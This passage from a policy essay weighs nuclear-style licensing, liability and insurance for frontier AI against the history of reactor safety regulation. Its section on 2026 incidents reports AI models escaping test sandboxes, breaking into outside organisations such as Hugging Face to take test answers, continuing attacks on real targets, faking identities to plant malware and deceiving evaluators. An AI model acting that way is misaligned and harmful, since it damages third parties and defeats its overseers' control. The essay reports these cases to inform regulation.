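or 98%. Someone who began with even odds that B was either this dangerous or perfectly safe would still put the chance of danger at 49.5% after 20 quiet years. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 quiet years. The first clear evidence would probably be a million deaths, and no company could pay for those afterwards.

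A licence lets the government act before the first accident, but it only helps if reviewers can recognise the danger from evidence other than accidents. Without such evidence, they would approve B along with everything else.

Some people also think deaths in one huge accident are worse than the same number spread out. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a mild version of this, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The proposal would have raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. On that scale B causes the equivalent of about 15,800 deaths a year and A still causes 1,000. The goals the NRC adopted have no such weighting, and the argument for licensing doesn't need it. Even if every death counts equally, we will discover A from experience in time, but probably not B.

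### How engineers estimated reactor risk

In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published the first major American study of reactor accidents, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. It calculated that an accident at a typical power reactor could, in the worst case, kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian (Wellock, 2021). The AEC's only estimate of the odds came from a poll of experts, who thought such an accident had roughly a one-in-a-million chance per *reactor-year*, meaning one reactor running for one year. The AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

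In the mid-1960s, the AEC tried to produce a better estimate of the chance of a major accident. One contractor had little operating data and could conclude only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. At that rate, 1,000 reactors could have two a year. A second estimate put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the study.

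Companies that sold reactors were sometimes even more confident. General Electric estimated that a reactor had less than a one in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down when it needed to. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated the chance at between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to produce the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. Nearly 60 experts worked on it. They used *fault trees*, which start from a failure such as "no cooling water reaches the core" and work backwards through the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

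Suppose a reactor needs at least one of its two pumps to stay cool, and each pump fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 times. But if both depend on a power supply that fails once in 1,000 times, the reactor loses its cooling about once in 900 times. Better pumps would hardly help, and an engineer who looked at each pump separately might never notice the problem.

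The AEC expected Rasmussen to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. His 1974 draft report put the chance at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times higher. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, rather than the dramatic accidents that had dominated licence reviews. The estimate was unreliable, and the NRC partly rejected the study in 1979 after critics attacked its data and calculations. That same year, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted after a small leak and a series of operator errors, the kinds of failure Rasmussen's team had identified as major risks.

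The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. The policy also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

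Engineers more often use *core damage frequency*, the yearly chance that a reactor's core suffers severe damage, with a benchmark of one in 10,000. The NRC's commissioners left that number out of the 1986 policy. When the staff later proposed making the prevention of severe core damage a separate safety goal, the commissioners declined, and they wanted the policy to say that safety goals are not limits. The 1986 policy also says the goals are not meant to be the sole basis for a licence, and a low calculated probability is still not enough by itself to get a reactor licensed.

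The two health goals also leave out much of the harm from a rare, severe accident, such as abandoned land and economic damage. Chernobyl cost the Soviet Union more than three times what it had gained from all its other nuclear plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2019). The group has long criticized the nuclear industry, but even if the true ratio was one to one, a single accident wiped out the benefits of decades of operation.

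### What the accident record shows

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents in which cores melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the old estimate of one in a million per reactor-year were right, we would expect 0.02 such accidents. At one in 17,000, we would expect about 1.2, and the chance of three or more would be about 12%.

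So the record rules out the first estimate and is roughly consistent with Rasmussen's, although his covered only American designs. It took decades and hundreds of reactors to learn even this much. The record is far too short to test the NRC's goal of one large release in a million reactor-years. At that rate, the 94 American reactors would take more than 10,000 years to produce one such release.

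### What AI researchers think the odds are

Frontier AI has no comparable record. There is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will wipe out humanity, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, so people in the field share personal guesses, which they call *p(doom)*. Some people use the term to mean only extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the best-known survey, questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16% because a minority gave much higher numbers. It asked others only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't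 be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so these answers are rough at best.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods. About 15% of the researchers invited took part, the invitation didn't mention risk, and people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the result. But the responses would look the same if people just write 5% for anything they think is unlikely but can't rule out. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates.

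Wording can change the answers a great deal. Two similar descriptions of AI able to do human work produced median dates more than 69 years apart, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The answers also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey.

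Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that when a University College London survey asked researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. This shows that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, since someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud or unemployment.

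People with a record of accurate forecasting, known as superforecasters, tend to give lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought them together with subject experts. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at about 2%, while the median expert put it at 12%. The groups still disagreed after months of debate. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly, so it is unclear how much it should count here. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that forecasters on public platforms also have less incentive to predict extinction, because they would not be alive to collect points for being right.

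In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a 62% chance of a much smaller event by 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission's experts estimated the chance of a major reactor accident without a method for calculating it, and the first serious calculation put the chance nearly sixty times higher. Today's estimates of AI catastrophe also lack a method and could be as wrong, in either direction. They show that many informed people can't dismiss the danger, but they are not precise enough to set a safety standard.

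### Capabilities and escapes in 2026

Developers' own tests give more direct evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a limited group access to its Mythos model, which it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). Such warnings deserve some suspicion because they also advertise the model's capability. A cancelled launch is harder to dismiss as advertising, and Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved one in the autumn after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

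OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July several of its models broke out of a sealed environment during a test of their hacking ability. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems and took the answers. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' usual refusals for the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

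Anthropic then searched its past tests and found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs, in which its models got into the real systems of outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had internet access because someone had misconfigured the test environment, not because they had broken out of it, and their instructions said they had no access. One model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

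More cases came out in August. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that a British evaluation caught agents built on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

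### What a near miss shows

None of these incidents killed anyone, and it is tempting to read them either as proof that disaster is close or as proof that the system copes. Suppose a catastrophe requires an escape ($E$), then seriously destructive behaviour ($D$), then a failure by everyone to stop it ($F$). Its probability is

$$P(E) \times P(D \mid E) \times P(F \mid E, D)$$

Anthropic's review is mostly evidence about the first term, the escape rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so 10 million similar runs a year would produce about 425 escapes. If one escape in a million led to catastrophe, there would be a catastrophe about every 2,350 years, or about every 24 years if it were one in 10,000. The review doesn't help to choose between these two assumptions. The escape rate also comes from hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

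Anthropic also saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The models were trying to pass a test, and most of them mistook the targets for part of it. These cases are weak evidence that an AI would scheme against humanity, but strong evidence that companies can lose control of a capable model without noticing.

Near misses are most useful to people who can act on them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening, but the reactor was at low power and they caught the problem in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was near full power and the operators took more than two hours to catch it. Nobody had warned them about Davis-Besse. They could have learned from it what to look for, even though one event was not enough to estimate the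 yearly odds of a meltdown.

### Known physics and speculation

Heidy Khlaaf objects that the nuclear comparison gives AI risk unearned credibility. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she argues that scientists have studied nuclear catastrophe meticulously since the Manhattan Project, whereas nobody has a scientific basis for saying how or when human-level AI will emerge, if it ever does. She still wants regulators to apply nuclear-level rigour to the harms AI already causes because, in her view, small failures compound into large ones.

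Her objection still has force against claims about extinction, because nobody can trace the steps from a current model to human extinction as an engineer can from a broken pipe to a meltdown. But the nuclear comparison doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. The worst case in WASH-740 was 3,400 deaths, and Congress required reactor licences for reasons other than a belief that a meltdown would kill everyone. An AI attack on hospitals or a power grid could do harm on that scale, and after July 2026 it is hard to call the necessary hacking ability hypothetical.

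Supporters of licensing can also reply that the government licensed reactors long before anyone could calculate the odds of an accident. According to the NRC, no method for quantifying the safety of ordinary American reactors existed until WASH-1400 in 1975, and dozens of reactors already had licences by then. Reviewers relied instead on pessimistic assumptions and defence in depth. So a regulator can set conditions without first knowing the probability of an accident.

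But the precedent is weaker than it looks. In 1957 nobody knew the odds of a reactor accident, but engineers knew how much radioactive material a core contained and could calculate roughly how far it might spread, so they could work out what a containment building had to hold. For frontier AI, nobody knows the odds or the worst case, and there is no agreed equivalent of a containment building.

Even with the physics to guide it, the AEC made a serious mistake. Until 1966 it licensed reactors on the assumption that containment would hold in any reactor accident. Its advisers then realised that a melted core in the new, larger reactors might breach containment. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that experts could no longer call widespread damage impossible, only very improbable.

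Some licence conditions make sense without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and these do carry over from nuclear power to AI. Anthropic says that it or its partner might have prevented its incidents by checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs in real time. An inspector could have required both without taking a view on extinction. But the inspector would have needed authority over testing, because the incidents happened outside any public release and a licence that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent them.

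### Deciding without the odds

Being unable to rule out a catastrophe is a poor reason on its own to require a licence, since nobody can rule one out for any new product. There also has to be a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen and some evidence that parts of that process work. Frontier AI now meets that standard for large cyberattacks, and less clearly for extinction.

The importance of the missing odds depends on which policy the government is considering. Suppose a full licence costs $10 billion a year, mostly in delayed products, and a lighter measure such as compulsory incident reporting costs $100 million. Suppose also that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would cost $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of world output and surely too low. The table shows the expert panel's medians as expected yearly losses and adds a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million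 a year.

| Estimate | Expected loss per year | Share of risk a $10 billion licence must remove | Share a $100 million measure must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, rapid progress (10% by 2100) | $140 billion | 7% | 0.07% |
| Catastrophe, slow progress (2% by 2100) | $27 billion | 37% | 0.4% |
| $100 billion event (62% by 2050) | $4 billion | Cannot break even | 2.5% |
| Sceptic's catastrophe (1 in 1,000,000 a year) | $100 million | Cannot break even | 100% |

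The lighter measure is worth trying on almost any view except the sceptic's. If progress is rapid, the licence is worth having even if it removes only a modest share of the risk. If progress is slow, the licence has to remove more than a third of a worldwide risk to be worth having, which would be difficult because it binds only the developers in one country. If the worst realistic outcome is a $100 billion disaster, a licence this expensive isn't worth having at all, although a cheaper one might be.

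Congress is considering a lighter measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders, and to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the reporting duty applies only outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which the bill's sponsors cite as an example, happened during a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

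Reporting also works only if there are warning signs to report. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about this, and some members expected smaller disasters to prompt tougher rules before a catastrophe could happen. If they are right, a government can start with reporting and add a licence when the reports get worse. If AI is more like activity B, there may be nothing to report until it is too late, so the licence would have to come first. The events of 2026 suggest that there will be some warnings, but Anthropic found its own warnings only by reviewing old tests after a rival's models had broken into another company.

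## Harm that falls on outsiders

The calculations in the last section included every dollar of damage, no matter who lost it. A government should count that way, but a developer weighing a precaution will mostly count the losses it expects to bear itself. If its model shuts down a hospital the developer has never dealt with, others bear most of the loss.

Harm to outsiders is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. Reactor accidents involve both externalities and tail risk, so people often confuse the two. Tail risk concerns how rare and how large a harm is, not who suffers it. A coal plant that gives its neighbours asthma creates an externality every day, so the harm is not rare. A climber alone on an icy ridge runs a small risk of a terrible outcome, but hardly anyone else shares that risk, and few people think climbers should need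 a licence.

Customers have some influence over how safe a product is. In *Liability for Accidents*, Steven Shavell (2008) notes that customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, so its maker has a reason to improve it even if nobody can sue. Hugging Face had no such protection when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test, because it had no part in the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it.

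Externalities are common, though, and governments rarely respond to them with a nuclear-style licence. Often they just let the victims sue. So AI's potential to hurt outsiders doesn't justify a licence until we know why lawsuits would not be enough.

### When safety rules beat lawsuits

Shavell also wrote the standard account of this choice, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). It compares liability with safety rules that a firm must obey whether or not it has hurt anyone. A licence is a strict version of such a rule. Whether liability or regulation works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

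Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which is an advantage when the firm understands its risks much better than officials do. A reactor operator knows its own plant best, but the NRC has watched dozens of reactors for decades and can spot patterns that no single owner would see. The gap in knowledge between a frontier developer and any regulator is larger, which favours liability. But this advantage depends on the developer knowing its own risks, and Anthropic didn't know about its models' break-ins until it searched its old records.

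Liability also suits AI less well than it suits reactors, because AI developers are less likely to be sued for the harm they cause. People notice a large release of radiation, although someone who develops cancer 20 years later will struggle to prove where it came from. Victims of an AI system may not notice anything, and the ones Anthropic reached hadn't. Even a victim who does notice may be unable to tell which model an attacker used. The blogger aashishreddy describes a model that contributes to a biological attack through several intermediate steps, which would make it hard for a court to hold the developer responsible.

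Running costs, however, favour lawsuits over regulation. Courts spend money on a case only after someone gets hurt, whereas a regulator needs staff every year, so *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* suggests that lawsuits may be the better tool for very unlikely events. This is a problem for supporters of licensing, whose case rests on an unlikely event. But the same work favours regulation when firms are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, and an AI catastrophe could be both very unlikely and too expensive for anyone to pay for.

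Whether the reviews are worth their cost depends on the size of the possible harm. The 17 reviews a year imagined earlier would cost $850 million. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $5 trillion is an expected loss of $5 billion a year, so the reviews would need to remove about a sixth of the risk to cover their cost. If the harm were $50 billion at the same odds, the expected loss would be only $50 million a year, far less than the reviews would cost, and it would be better to leave the matter to the courts.

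### A firm that cannot pay

A firm's ability to pay matters most for a catastrophe. Lawsuits don't fully deter a firm that could not pay for all the harm it might cause, which lawyers call *judgment-proof*. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they can lose. In one of his examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on making it safe.

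Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this into symbols. Let $x$ be what a firm spends on precautions, $p(x)$ the chance of an accident given that spending, and $h$ the harm. Society wants to minimise

$$x + p(x)\,h$$

If the firm has assets of $y$ and victims sue with probability $q$, the firm minimises

$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y)$$

The two match only if someone is certain to sue and the firm can pay in full.

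Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Spending $2 billion would cut that chance to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall from $50 billion to $25 billion, a saving of more than twelve times the cost. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so even if someone were sure to sue, its own expected loss would fall only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. It declines because the precaution costs more than it would save the company. If victims would sue only half the time, the company would save only $0.25 billion.

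The developer in this example knows the odds exactly and isn't reckless, and a court would hold it fully responsible. Its managers might buy the precaution anyway because they don't want to hurt people, but a rival with fewer scruples would then have $2 billion more to spend on its next model.

The result depends on the size of the firm. A developer that stood to lose $400 billion would break even on the precaution. One worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic was when its shares began trading, would come out $10 billion ahead and should take it. But it would still refuse a precaution that cost $15 billion, even though society would gain $10 billion from it. So the largest developers are less judgment-proof than people often assume, at least for deterrence. A smaller company with the same model would have much less incentive to take precautions.

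Victims would receive only a small part of that $2 trillion, however. Most of it reflects the future profits investors expect, and the company's shares would be worth little after it had caused the worst industrial disaster in history. The owners would also lose some of the money without any lawsuit, because customers would leave, so liability deters them less than the $2 trillion suggests.

A licence is only one way to deal with this. Shavell's 2008 article also lists minimum asset requirements, criminal penalties, and liability for another party that has some control over the firm. For AI, that party might be a large investor. A government could also tax the firm on its expected harm. In the example, buying the precaution would cut the developer's tax from $50 billion to $25 billion, so the developer would buy it. But officials would have to know the odds of harm to set the tax, and nobody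 knows them for AI.

### How the Price-Anderson Act handles reactors

In the 1950s, a severe reactor accident could have cost far more than any electricity company owned, and companies were unwilling to build plants that might bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability and guarantees some money for victims.

The US Price-Anderson Act makes a reactor's owner responsible for all the damages courts award to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to spend years proving that someone was careless. Every other property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents, so people near a plant have no other insurer to claim from.

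The money comes in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, about $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

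The first three layers total about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability is capped at that amount. The 95 reactors are the 94 in operation plus a retired one at San Onofre in California that still takes part, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In 2024 Congress extended the Act for 40 years, to the end of 2065.

Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. But the pool also gives every owner a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants. The private insurance costs much less, with an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025.

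No American nuclear accident has come close to the liability limit. Three Mile Island, the most expensive so far, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Fukushima is a better guide to a severe accident, and the damage to the public there has passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, with three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

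Critics call the Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability a subsidy, because nuclear plant owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims an assured source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not. Both sides seem right. Up to $16.3 billion, the Act deals well with the risk that an owner can't afford to compensate victims. Above that limit, owners owe nothing more, however rich they are, so liability gives them no reason to prevent the additional harm. Any reason to prevent it has to come from something else, such as the licence.

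### Copying the Act for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for frontier AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so they would claim from the developer and not from, say, the company that rented it computers. Liability would also be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance.

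Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because of the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets, and partly because of how developers compete. The developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to spend the least on safety and move the fastest, so the company with the worst judgement may get ahead. A premium turns a vague future cost into a bill that every developer has to pay this year, even if it thinks the risk is low.

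The proposal also relies on insurers to act as inspectors. Because there would be too few accidents to learn from, they would have to study how a disaster could happen, check what developers were doing, and pay for safety research. Insurers normally hesitate to pay for research that their competitors can use, but Trout expects them to pool their resources to cover risks this large, as nuclear insurers did. Trout thinks this could work better than anything public agencies can manage now, but doesn't think it could fully replace regulation.

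*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. Insurers can't avoid that uncertainty because they have to quantify the risk.

Aashishreddy argues that nuclear insurers could set premiums according to risk because reactor designs changed slowly, physics limited the ways they could fail, and past incidents provided some data. AI systems change quickly, nobody understands well how they fail, and there has been no catastrophe to learn from. Insurers would need standard safety tests, and probably much better ways of seeing what goes on inside a model, before they could charge a careful developer less than a careless one.

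Trout would reply that nuclear insurers also lacked accident data and worked from models of how an accident could happen. That is true, but they protected themselves by selling very little cover. In 1957 they offered $60 million per plant, when the government's worst-case estimate of property damage was $7 billion. Even now, after decades of experience, they will sell at most $500 million of cover for one site.

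Insurers and developers would also argue about what the policy covered. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over how to define an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover to require for incidents of different sizes. Nobody died in the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, but lawyers could argue for years over whether it "easily could have" caused a catastrophe.

### Would insurance be enough?

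If insurers can price the risk, compulsory insurance would work rather like a licence, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally operate. The insurer could set conditions and withdraw cover if the developer broke them. Someone who dislikes government licensing might reasonably prefer this, since an insurer that asks for too little loses its own money.

But an insurer's losses are also capped. With a $500 million policy, it pays the same for a $1 billion disaster as for a $5 trillion one. In the earlier example, halving the risk would save that insurer $2.5 million in expected claims, so it would have no reason to insist on a $2 billion precaution.

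A much higher limit would help less than one might hope. Trout suggests that raising the limit far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. At $200 billion, halving the risk would save the insurer $1 billion, which is not enough to pay for the precaution. For a developer worth $2 trillion, a $200 billion limit would weaken the incentive to be careful, because without a limit it could lose ten times as much in court. Trout wanted the limit to be well above what developers could pay, which would now require a far higher limit.

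It is also unclear who could sell that much cover. A $200 billion policy would be 400 times the largest one available to a reactor site. Sharing the loss through a pool like the reactor owners' would be much harder with so few AI developers. If five of them formed one, each would owe $40 billion after an accident, just when investors were pulling out of the whole industry.

Trout would leave strictly uninsurable risks to the government, which is roughly what the Price-Anderson Act does. But a government that insures the largest losses has the same reason as any insurer to inspect and set conditions, and the power to refuse cover until it is satisfied would be very close to the power to license.

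Shavell noticed another weakness of insurance in 1986. If insurers can't tell how well an electricity company trains its operators, a company with full cover has less reason to train them. An insurer covering AI could check whether a test environment connects to the internet, but would find it much harder to check whether a model had picked up a dangerous goal in training. A government inspector would face the same difficulty, so this is a reason to doubt inspection as well as insurance.

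Shavell's model suggests using liability and regulation together in most cases. A regulator that can't tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, and that standard will be too lax for the most dangerous firms. Liability gives those firms a reason to do more than the standard requires. Regulation alone does just as well when firms expect to pay for so little of the harm that liability wouldn't lead any of them to exceed the standard.

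Harm to outsiders is a reason to require a licence mainly when a disaster could be too large for developers and their insurers to pay for. For smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, strict liability with compulsory insurance could provide most of the protection, provided that victims can find out whose model caused the harm. For someone who thinks $5 trillion disasters are unrealistic, harm to outsiders probably justifies only liability and insurance.

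### Benefits fall on outsiders too

People outside the transaction also receive benefits they don't pay for. A reactor can replace a coal plant and give a whole region cleaner air. If a model helps chemists find a new drug, patients who have never heard of the model's developer may live longer. A licensing requirement that delays these benefits hurts some of the people it is meant to protect.

Reactors that were built late or never built give an idea of the cost. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, says American reactors avoid 447 million metric tons of carbon emissions a year, or about 4.8 million tons per reactor. If each ton does $50 of damage, a reactor that opens a year late costs the public about $240 million. This assumes that fossil fuels would supply the missing electricity, that the late reactor would have been an average one, and that licensing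 caused the delay. The $50 figure is illustrative, and including other air pollution would raise the cost.

The harm from delay has to be weighed against the harm from accidents. There have been three major accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years. If each had cost as much as Fukushima, $90 billion, the average would be $13.5 million for each year that a reactor runs, or $540 million over a 40-year licence. An extra year of review would therefore have to remove about 44% of the accident risk to justify the delay. If a ton of carbon does $150 of damage, the delay costs more than $700 million, and the extra year would not be worth it even if it made the reactor perfectly safe.

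This is a stronger argument against adding a year to the review than against having a review at all. The accident rate comes from reactors that mostly had to satisfy a regulator, and it might have been much higher without one. Still, a safety rule can cause more harm than it prevents, and hardly anyone will notice, because people who fall ill from coal smoke don't know that a reactor would have spared them.

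The same calculation for AI depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. Suppose a licence forces the developer in the earlier example to take its $2 billion precaution, but delays the model by a year, and the model would have brought outsiders $1 billion of benefits a month. The precaution is worth $25 billion, so after subtracting its cost and the $12 billion of lost benefits, the public comes out $11 billion ahead. If the worst case is $1 trillion, the precaution is worth only $5 billion and the public ends up $9 billion behind. With a delay of two months, the licence would be worth having in both cases. A government that wants to license AI should therefore care a great deal about how quickly its reviewers can work.

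Benefits to outsiders also complicate the case for liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, so a firm that took every sensible precaution may still lose a lawsuit. If most of the benefit of its work goes to other people, the fear of losing may lead it to abandon work that society would want done. They propose setting safety standards in advance and letting firms that meet them pay reduced damages, or in some cases none. A licence that limited damages in this way could encourage AI development, much as Congress hoped the 1957 Act would encourage reactors. But a developer that owed no damages would have no financial reason to fix a danger that the regulator had missed.

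## Reliance on the developer's own safety analysis

A regulator is likely to miss a danger the developer has missed, because most of what the regulator reads comes from the developer. This applies to reactors as well as AI, since the NRC reviews an applicant's safety analysis but does not produce a full one of its own.

NRC staff repeat some of the most important calculations with the agency's own computer codes, such as TRACE, which models how water and steam move through a reactor during an accident. Once the plant is running, inspectors check a sample of the equipment against the paperwork. They might check whether a pump delivers as much water as the analysis assumed.

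Sampling catches general carelessness much better than it catches a single hidden flaw. Suppose a plant has 1,000 important components and inspectors check 50 at random. If the operator has neglected 50 of the 1,000, the inspectors have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one component is faulty, they have a 5% chance of finding it. So the operator's own analysis has to catch most isolated faults, however good the inspectors are.

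### One temperature limit from start to finish

The temperature limit for the fuel's metal tubes, called cladding, shows how the NRC and the company divide the work. If a reactor loses its cooling water, the cladding's zirconium alloy heats up and reacts with steam, giving off hydrogen and more heat. The alloy also becomes brittle, so it may shatter when the emergency water arrives.

The government sets the limit on how hot the fuel cladding may get. The Atomic Energy Commission chose 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in a rule published in January 1974, after a long public hearing in which critics and some of the government's own scientists attacked the industry's calculations. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, as the rule is titled in the Code of Federal Regulations, also limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness and hydrogen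 to 1% of the maximum the metal could produce.

The applicant itself must calculate the effects of pipe breaks of many sizes, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system. It can use a deliberately pessimistic method prescribed by the rules or a realistic one. With the realistic method, it must compare the results with experiments and allow for errors, so that there is a high probability of staying under the limit. The NRC treats 95% as high enough. In 2007 the safety analysis for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona put the worst case at 2,110 degrees.

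The NRC must approve the method used in the applicant's safety analysis, and it can simulate the same accident with its own code, TRACE. This comparison would be of little use if both codes had the same errors, so the government also paid for experiments. Starting in the late 1970s, engineers at a small test reactor in Idaho simulated pipe breaks and compared the results with predictions from computer codes.

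The rules also set out what happens when a calculation is wrong. A company that finds an error affecting the temperature must report it at least once a year. If the error changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 degrees, the company must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Small errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, so one that adds 30 degrees and one that subtracts 30 count as 60. If the corrected temperature exceeds the limit, the company must propose immediate steps to fix the problem. The NRC can also restrict a reactor's operation because the calculation doesn't meet the rules, without showing that the fuel would overheat.

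Outsiders can also challenge the limit. In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, the NRC denied two petitions from Mark Leyse, who cited fuel-damage experiments to argue that the rules were not cautious enough. Ralph Meyer instead petitioned the NRC in 2022 to remove the temperature limit altogether. Neither man changed the limit, but each could dispute a published number, and the NRC had to respond.

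### What the 2026 proposal would change

The 2,200-degree limit still stands. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would keep the limit in the existing rule and add a second rule that companies could choose instead. The second rule would move the limit into guidance, so a company could argue for a different one, but the NRC would still have to approve it. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale described a narrower rule as the first major reactor change the NRC had finalised under the same executive order.

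The optional rule would also relax the analysis of the largest pipe breaks, which experts expect less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. In the most common type of American reactor, these are breaks in the main pipes, about 30 inches across, but not in the smaller pipes that branch off them. Companies would still have to analyse these breaks but could use a best estimate with no allowance for uncertainty.

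A panel of experts estimated the frequency of 1 in 100,000, because large pipes break too rarely for anyone to calculate it from actual breaks. The NRC has since compared the panel's estimates with decades of records of cracks and leaks, which usually come before a break. Nobody can check AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe this way.

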